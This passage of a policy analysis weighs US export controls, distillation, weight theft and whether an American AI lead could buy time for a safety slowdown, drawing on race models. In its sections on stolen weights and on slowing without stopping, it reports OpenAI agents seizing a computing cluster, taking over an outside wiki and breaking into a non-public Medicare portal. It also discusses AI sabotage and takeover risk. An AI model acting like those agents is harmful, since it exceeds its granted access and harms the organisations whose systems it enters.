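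The legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau says a 2023 rule already banned renting when a Chinese company was the main user, which surprised much of the industry. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this power. The House passed that bill by 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate has not passed it. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access and would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

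The rental limit is also hard to reconcile with the policy on direct sales. The bureau approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers, more than 1,100 times the amount that a Chinese company may rent at one foreign data centre without a licence.

### Smuggling, and chips that report their location

In 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China, slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales there in its best quarter of the year. Nobody outside the trade knows what share of all smuggling the case represents. Anthropic also cites reports by US officials and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

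Renting was probably a larger leak than the diverted servers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The forecast may be far too high, and it may include customers with no link to China, but even a quarter of it would be several times the value of the diverted servers.

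The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department a year from passage to require that exported advanced chips carry some means of showing whether they have ended up in a forbidden country. One method is to have a computer at a known location send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, and in practice within about 200, since light moves more slowly in optical fibre. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, but inspectors would then know which buyer to visit.

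The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that such mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location. That weakens the technical objection, at least for customers who cooperate.

The bill may be too weak in other ways. In the version that a House committee passed in March, location checks were only one of about four options, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could instead choose "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises, and a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, wants random or short-notice visits like those nuclear inspectors make. Location-tracking technology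 could also help to check compliance with a treaty.

### Chipmaking machines and Chinese chips

Export controls on chipmaking machines take effect more slowly than controls on chips, but their effects last longer because a lithography machine can produce chips for many years. IFP puts tighter controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment first among its measures for extending the US lead. China cannot buy EUV machines, but it still buys other chipmaking equipment, and ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

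The Match Act would have the US negotiate with allies over what ASML, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron and others may sell, and then impose American controls on those companies directly. Restricted machines already in China need regular maintenance. An earlier draft would have banned foreign companies from servicing them, but the drafters recently softened the bill to allow servicing with American permission.

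Huawei can ship more AI chips each year and still fall further behind Nvidia in total computing power. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' production plans in which Huawei makes only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A drop from 4% to 2% would mean that Nvidia's output grew by twice the factor that Huawei's did, however fast Huawei grew. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

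The H200s held up in Hong Kong slightly outnumber the chips Huawei shipped in six months, and each is more powerful than Huawei's. Letting them in would have done more for Chinese AI companies this year than half a year of Huawei's growth.

China also cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese executives say they are short of compute. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of access to controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Such statements carry some weight because they contradict Beijing's official line that controls are futile, though companies that want to buy more chips have a reason to complain about shortages.

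### Distillation

American companies bar Chinese labs from their best models, but the labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have publicly condemned it. A Chinese state-owned outlet has described it as a "back door" that the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said it spared them the work of building their own training data. Chinese labs also use American models as assistants in AI research, as American labs do, according to Anthropic, and preventing distillation does not stop them from using the models to write code.

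Distillation is hard to stop because the answers a rival wants are the same ones the company sells. If a lab needs ten million answers and spreads the work over ten thousand accounts, each account asks for only a thousand, which an ordinary business customer might do in a week. To catch the lab, the company has to notice that many accounts are asking similar questions or paying in similar ways. It then has to block them without driving off real customers, and the lab can still open more accounts.

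Withholding a model works better. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so outsiders had few answers to copy. But a company that pays for its research by selling access cannot withhold its best models for long. A country that wanted to slow down might find withholding them easier, since rivals cannot collect answers from models that nobody outside the company can use.

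Washington's response so far consists mostly of proposals. The White House science office has issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal, and wants AI companies to share what they learn about attackers with one another and with the government. IFP also wants to involve the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the government's AI testing centre. A law would not deter a company in China with no American assets unless breaking it also meant losing access to American chips.

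IFP thinks distillation cuts the Chinese lag roughly in half, so the lag should be growing if the companies' defences against distillation are working well. It showed no sign of growing by July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by less than the recent Chinese average on Epoch AI's index. This is a weak test, since much of K3's performance came from its size, but it gives no reason to think that distillation has become much harder.

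### Stolen weights

A trained model consists of its parameters, also called weights. Distillation produces an imitation, usually a weaker one, but someone who copies the weights has the model itself and can run it without any safeguards the company put around it. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on a single disk.

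Theft would do the most damage during a slowdown. A leader that keeps advancing would soon have a better model than the stolen one, but a leader that has paused could lose its whole lead in models in a single theft. It would still have more chips, so it could run more copies and do more experiments. Chip controls therefore also limit the damage from theft.

The US has no general rule on weight security. The AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on the weights of some models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Removing it probably did little harm, since export licensing does not stop theft. IFP recommends that the War Department, the intelligence agencies, government research centres and the government's AI testing body agree on security guidelines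 and test them in a government facility. It also recommends that intelligence agencies do more to counter threats to AI companies.

A company's own AI models may also threaten its security. In the OpenAI accident in July, the agents took over one of the company's computing clusters. It is hard to be confident that defences which failed against a company's own test models would stop a foreign intelligence service, though OpenAI was running those models with fewer safeguards than usual.

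### How much lead tighter controls could add

Anthropic's paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and spreads its AI through the economy and abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the US does nothing or loosens the rules. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but Chinese industry and the armed forces adopt them faster. American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet much of China's demand, so Huawei can sell its chips abroad and build cheap data centres across poorer countries.

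The bad scenario is close to the present, in which Chinese models are already only a few months behind. It differs mostly in how widely China uses AI and how much of it China exports. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it gains commercially from the policies it recommends. Neither scenario covers the case where the US tightens its controls and Chinese companies keep up anyway.

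Under IFP's rule of thumb, each doubling of the compute ratio adds about 3.25 months of lead, which gives a rough check on the figure of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead would need an effective ratio of about 13 to 1. IFP already puts the top American labs' advantage at about 16 to 1, so ending distillation completely would be enough to reach the lower end of the range. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of about 170 to 1, far beyond what any control now under discussion could produce.

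Tighter chip controls add less by this measure. Anthropic cites a study in which stronger restrictions would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Parrack estimates the present ratio at 9 to 1, and going from 9 to 11 adds only about one month to the lead. Controls matter more for preserving the lead than for extending it. If unrestricted sales let China double its compute relative to America's, the US would lose more than three months.

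However, the rule of thumb comes from a period when people did most of the research. Anthropic argues that compute will become more valuable as models take over more of that work, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers, whose discoveries improve the next models. If this is right, the same compute ratio will produce a longer lead in 2028 than it does now. Nobody has measured this effect across the two countries.

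IFP's other measures for extending the lead include having the bureau track where American chips are sold. The last two are for Congress to ensure that the US has enough electricity for AI and that companies can get permission to build data centres. Adding American compute raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute, as reducing China's does.

### The case against the controls

A Townhall columnist compares the controls with a 1998 law he voted for in Congress. Lawmakers feared that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, so they put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls, and the American industry suffered. He thinks Huawei's growth is the start of the same pattern, and that customers elsewhere may also turn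 away from American chips if the rules become too burdensome.

The comparison holds only in part. Foreign companies could already build satellites in 1998, but no company except ASML can build an EUV machine. China's main programmes to make its own advanced chips, including Made in China 2025, also began years before the October 2022 controls. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's progress towards making its own. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s suggests that it will protect its chipmakers whether or not Washington allows sales.

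Controls may still give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. How much that matters depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. Someone who expects this within two or three years can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, but the exchange looks much worse to someone who expects it to take fifteen years.

The industry's other main complaint is losing revenue that helps to pay for research on the next chips. The loss looks small for Nvidia at present. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said that the November rule would not reduce the company's overall revenue, because other customers are waiting for every advanced chip it can make. While that lasts, chips kept from Chinese companies go to other companies' data centres, often American ones. The loss is more serious for ASML, which cannot count on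 new buyers to replace a fifth of its revenue.

Of the objections to export controls, the risk of Chinese retaliation has the most recent evidence behind it. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. It put export controls on some of them in April 2025 and widened them sharply that October, then suspended the wider controls as part of a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. The US suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. Both governments have just renewed these suspensions for about two months. China's runs until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the US suspension ends on 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of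 Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Chip controls strain this truce. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In October, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, and after the November rule its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Supporters of the controls can reply that China restricts whatever gives it leverage, whatever the US does, and that it has not yet carried out this latest threat. But the rare-earth controls show that China can do real harm, and the defence bill could write the next American restrictions into law just as both suspensions run out.

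## How much time could the lead buy?

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Dario Amodei explained how a lead could make AI safer. If the United States and China were level, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and almost nothing would hold either back. If the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front. American companies could gain such a lead by speeding up, but that would use up the time they wanted for safety. Export controls would instead widen the gap by slowing China. Amodei offered this as a guess and said it might be futile.

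The US never gained the two-year lead, and China now lags by about seven months. Six months would have been a quarter of the two-year lead, and the same share of the current lag is less than two months.

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed slowing down. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good use for the time, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run the labs more carefully, work on alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside models and test them for longer.

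His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Agreeing with competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, so the companies would need a government waiver. Finally, the US and other democracies would try to reach verifiable agreements with China.

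The American lead limits how much the companies could do in the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei therefore also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He backs the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, three export-control bills that lawmakers have been negotiating to include in the annual defence bill.

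*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking the US to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if the wider lead comes from holding China back, as he said in 2025. Timing is a more serious problem, because Amodei fears that a swarm of agents able to do enormous damage may be only 6 to 12 months away, and the measures that would widen the lead need several years to work.

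### What companies would have to do

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed list of domestic rules, *How to pace the US frontier*, soon after the open letter in July. The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers and none to train better models. A less drastic rule sets minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

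Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. They would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects involve both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of nearly everything they counted as safety work, so a company that passed off capability research as safety work would be helping its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data, since otherwise a friendly customer could generate training data for them.

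The group suggested a different kind of rule, which would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with research. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. The more AI speeds up research, the more the rule would slow progress, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research should expect the rule to have little effect on progress.

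The group's last option is for the government to cap each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, as estimated by outside assessors, at perhaps 1% a month. The group concedes that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies could still move quickly when they could show that it was safe, but the cap depends on assessors who can make accurate estimates and resist pressure from the companies.

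In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. To pace the frontier, he would rather let the government block models that exceed set thresholds but lack matching safeguards than cap the compute companies use for research.

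Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller experiments continued. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

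*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would buy. A 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

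Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring how far the delay set Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland was measuring how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so both could be right. A five-month delay would use up most of a seven-month US lead if Chinese companies kept going at full speed.

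Outsiders cannot easily verify a voluntary delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins, and the company decides where safety work ends and capability work starts. Anthropic probably did move the date, since it mentioned a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports on the blog thezvi that the labs have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

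### How long would a leader that stopped stay ahead?

The answer depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the clearest model of this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the follower's progress into two parts:

progress per month = a + δ × G

Here *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G is the capability gap between the two, and δ (delta) is the fraction of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, through distillation, published papers, theft or anything else. When the leader stops, the follower's own research continues, but it learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

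Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind but keeping pace, so it gains about 16.7 points a month. If four fifths of that is spillover from the leader, the follower gets 13.3 points a month from spillover and 3.4 from its own research, so δ is about 13%. If the leader then stops, the follower gains about 69 points in the first six months, by which time spillover has fallen to about four points a month. The last 31 points take another six months, so the follower needs 12 months to close a gap that the leader crossed in six.

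In Gan's main version, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap per month, and spillover supplies 81% of its initial progress. The follower still takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

Gan took the 12 months from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which judged that Chinese companies were four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan combined that catch-up time with a six-month lag, the middle of the range, and calculated how much spillover would make the two consistent. The 81% therefore rests on two judgements rather than on data, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lag would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from spillover, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

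Gan also tested followers that do more of their own research, keeping the lag at six months. The table shows how long each would take to catch up with a leader that stopped. The compute ratios come from the square-root rule linking compute to research speed, which Gan's model also uses.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Compute ratio this implies | Share of follower's initial progress from spillover | Months to catch a halted leader |
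|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's main case) | 58 to 1 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 14 to 1 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 6 to 1 | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 2 to 1 | None | 6.0 |

Few estimates of the labs' compute come near 58 to 1. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is close to the second row, which would give the US a little over nine months. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 falls between the last two rows, which would give it about seven. Chinese labs may be slower than their compute alone would make them, for reasons such as losing researchers to American companies. So 12 months is possible, but it looks like the optimistic end of the range.

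A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research, as chip controls do, or by reducing spillover, as better security does. In the simpler version of Gan's model, cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. In the full version, halving spillover adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. Both gains are far short of the two years Amodei had in mind in 2025. Gan doesn't consider the cost or feasibility of either measure.

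### How a slowdown at home could raise the danger

The lead is only useful if the time it gives makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the scenario, the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, is 80% if both countries race. If the leader stops for 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%.

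Other rules do worse than no rule. Gan tested a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that researchers must use models from some months earlier. Considered alone, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the older-model rule. But with the follower racing, the worldwide chance rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-model rule.

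This is because both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are strongest. At full speed, the second half of the climb in capability takes only the last three of the 18 months, and Gan assigns three quarters of the danger to that half. If the leader spends much longer on it, the follower catches up, and the world has two sets of very dangerous systems instead of one. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. A leader that devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety lowers the worldwide chance to 41%.

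All these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the 12-month pause and 99% with the race. These percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, and it is relevant to Amodei's waiting period, which is the same kind of rule as Gan's limit to older models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would presumably do less harm than a long one in this scenario, but also less good if no rival were racing.

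### Slowing down without stopping

Stopping altogether uses up the lead fastest. Parrack thinks the US could instead stay ahead using only part of its compute. If a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, it could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its own compute. With 57%, or twice what the Chinese lab has, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack would use the rest for safety and security while the lead continued to grow.

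The same reasoning works for the two countries. Suppose the US has nine units of compute to China's one, and China puts half of its unit into research. If one American project puts the same amount into research, the US has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China has left. If four American labs each did so, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

The argument assumes that the two sides' models are equally capable, and it counts only the Chinese lab's own research. With spillover added, a leader that matches the follower's own speed will not fall behind, but its lead will keep shrinking. In the 100-point example, the leader would have to move at about 60% of full speed to keep half of its lead, which takes about 36% of its research compute under the square-root rule. The US could therefore give up a large share of its research compute and stay ahead, but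 with a smaller lead and so less time to respond if something went wrong.

Parrack also doubts that going at full speed is the fastest way to make progress. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to accidents, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Over the summer, besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents took over a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is a good argument for more care, but it shows only that some slowing would save more time than it lost. A cap that cut research by half would need to prevent a great many accidents to do the same.

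### Slower research or later releases

Chinese companies learn from American models, so slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China. A ChinaTalk analysis calls this learning "drafting" and examines two ways the US might slow down.

The first is to limit what goes into research, either compute or the use of AI to automate it. The writer concludes that this would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. By IFP's rule of thumb, each doubling of the compute ratio adds about 3.25 months of lead. Halving American research compute would therefore reduce a 6.5-month lead to a little over three months, and cutting it to a quarter would eliminate the lead.

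A rule that left only 5% of compute for capability research would go much further. If labs now spend about half their compute on it, as Gan assumes, the rule would be a tenfold cut, equivalent to losing almost 11 months of lead. The real effect should be smaller, because the lead would shrink gradually and China would have less to copy as American progress slowed. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead even with 5%, but the follower has very little research capacity of its own. Gan's conclusion therefore seems sound for moderate limits but doubtful for a severe one.

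In the writer's other scenario, American companies would continue their research as usual but release each new model later. If drafting moves China forward by about six months and American companies hold their models for an extra six, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same and might grow. The delay would give safety testers more time before the public gets a model, but it isn't pacing, because the models inside the companies would improve as fast as ever.

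Withholding a model also prevents distillation that other defences struggle to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and related measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. When OpenAI's own testers tried to recover hidden reasoning, their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. But a coding agent has to show its user which files it edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese labs can train on those steps. They also seem to have copied coding more than anything else. MiniMax's campaign against Anthropic, which focused on coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs that Anthropic disclosed in February.

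Longer testing would cost the companies sales, though the writer doubts that the lost customers would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

Release delays and waiting periods can work against each other. Under the AI Futures Project's limit on newer models, the public would probably get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The project counts this as an advantage because it gives society time to adjust. But Chinese labs would get the model early too. A lab with enough fraudulent accounts could spend 90 days distilling an American model, or using it to write research code, while the company that built the model was forbidden to use it for the same purpose. A waiting period therefore uses up less of the lead if companies also hold back the release or get much better at keeping Chinese labs out.

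### Ways the lead could disappear

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its companies' compute and the US does not. If the US had nine times as much compute as China, a single project with all of China's compute would match any American lab that had a ninth of the US total. The US could pool its own compute in response, although an antitrust waiver for agreeing on speed limits might not cover merging projects. Pooling would also leave Chinese companies with less compute for their customers, which would work against the government's main goal of spreading AI through the economy. The US could also relax its own limits as soon as it saw such a project forming.

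Export controls could also fail during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project responds that the US can speed up again if China is about to take the lead. A paused lab keeps its chips and continues to buy more. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab returns from a 12-month pause with four times the compute and does research about twice as fast as it would have with the same models a year earlier.

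But officials would have to notice the danger in time. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed American models ranged from a month and a half to six months, depending on the test. A government that ordered a five-month slowdown based on the higher figure could find that it had already lost the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued against slowing down by saying that, with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). That is also a reason to measure the lag much better before using up any of the lead, and to use it in small amounts.

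Theft could suddenly end the lead whether the US races or slows down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a government's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it almost as soon as they do. Slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the US further ahead when the lead matters most.

The hardest question is when to use the time. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems can help most with safety research. It objects to using a fixed share of compute because most of the extra months would come early, while models are still fairly weak. In Gan's model, slowing down late lets the follower catch up at the worst moment. The model finds that if progress takes 18 months at full speed, the leader should pause at the start, partly because safety knowledge gained early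 protects every later model. If progress takes 36 months, the best time to pause is almost 15 months in. The right moment therefore depends on how fast AI research will speed up, which nobody knows in advance.

### Is a year or two enough?

Amodei believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In his second essay he wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it was not.

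Lifland and the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years. They do not expect anyone to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI systems do much of the safety research. They estimate that the US could gain at most a year or so alone, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. They would therefore have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

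The group's own example shows how the two sides can view the same outcome differently. The group guesses, for illustration, that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with a well-run domestic ceiling on risk. Someone could fairly say the ceiling greatly reduces the risk, but nobody would call a 40% risk very small.

Amodei's own premises also make a slowdown of a year or two hard to achieve. He holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, which is about seven months, or perhaps nine if unreleased models count. The rest would have to come from stronger export controls, which take years to work, from an agreement with China, or from the slowdown in Chinese progress that would follow an American one.

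Gan's scenario suggests that this last effect could be large. If the leader gives a quarter of its compute to safety and moves at the slowest pace that still keeps it ahead to the end, the climb takes 47 months instead of 18. But the chance of catastrophe falls only from 80% to 67%, because the follower's unrestricted systems grow more dangerous in the meantime. American caution would reduce the risk much more if Chinese labs were careful too.

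Amodei wants an agreement with China, so he and Lifland differ mainly over whether the US can manage without one. Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country. If Amodei would accept such a pause, China is his main obstacle, and an agreement could remove it. Otherwise, his underlying disagreement with Lifland is about how soon anyone can build superintelligence safely, and a longer lead would not settle that.

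## Does seeking a larger lead make the race safer or more dangerous?

Estimates of how much time a lead could provide rest on two doubtful assumptions, that the leader would use the time for safety and that its rival would only try to catch up. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013, and in most of their models a leader who is far enough ahead can be careful without losing the race. The results are less reassuring when the lead is modest, the rival is hostile, or neither side knows how far along the other is.

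### How a lead makes room for caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

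Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below 0.2, and such a win is worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2, a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, so the second team has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

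In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead over the second team | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

In this calculation, doubling the lead lowers the chance of disaster as much as halving the enmity. A policy that widens the lead but makes the rival more hostile can therefore leave the risk unchanged. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60%. Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the more the follower is tempted to win by taking less care, the less careful the leader can be.

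### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) included luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chance of winning.

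Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger or increase it. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close may abandon safety to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. It is unknown whether an AI race would be decisive, but a loop in which each model builds a better one might make it so.

Their main historical case is the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the US hurried to build missiles of its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles while the US had 40, but the US went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The researchers chose the case to illustrate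 their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it shows how a country can race against a lead that its rival does not have. Estimates of China's lag in AI vary enough that the same mistake is possible.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lead can even increase the danger. A lead helps if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, because the laggard then waits until it understands the technology better. But a capable and very hostile laggard may deploy a risky system early because it has no other chance of winning. In that case, the risk to both sides would fall if the laggard caught up. Chinese companies are certainly capable, so on this account the effect of a larger American lead depends on how hostile Beijing becomes.

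A laboratory experiment offers weak evidence that people take more risks when they are behind in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for more money and a growing chance of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and players who were ahead chose it less. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after both of their planned hypotheses had failed, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move was a more reliable predictor. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone.

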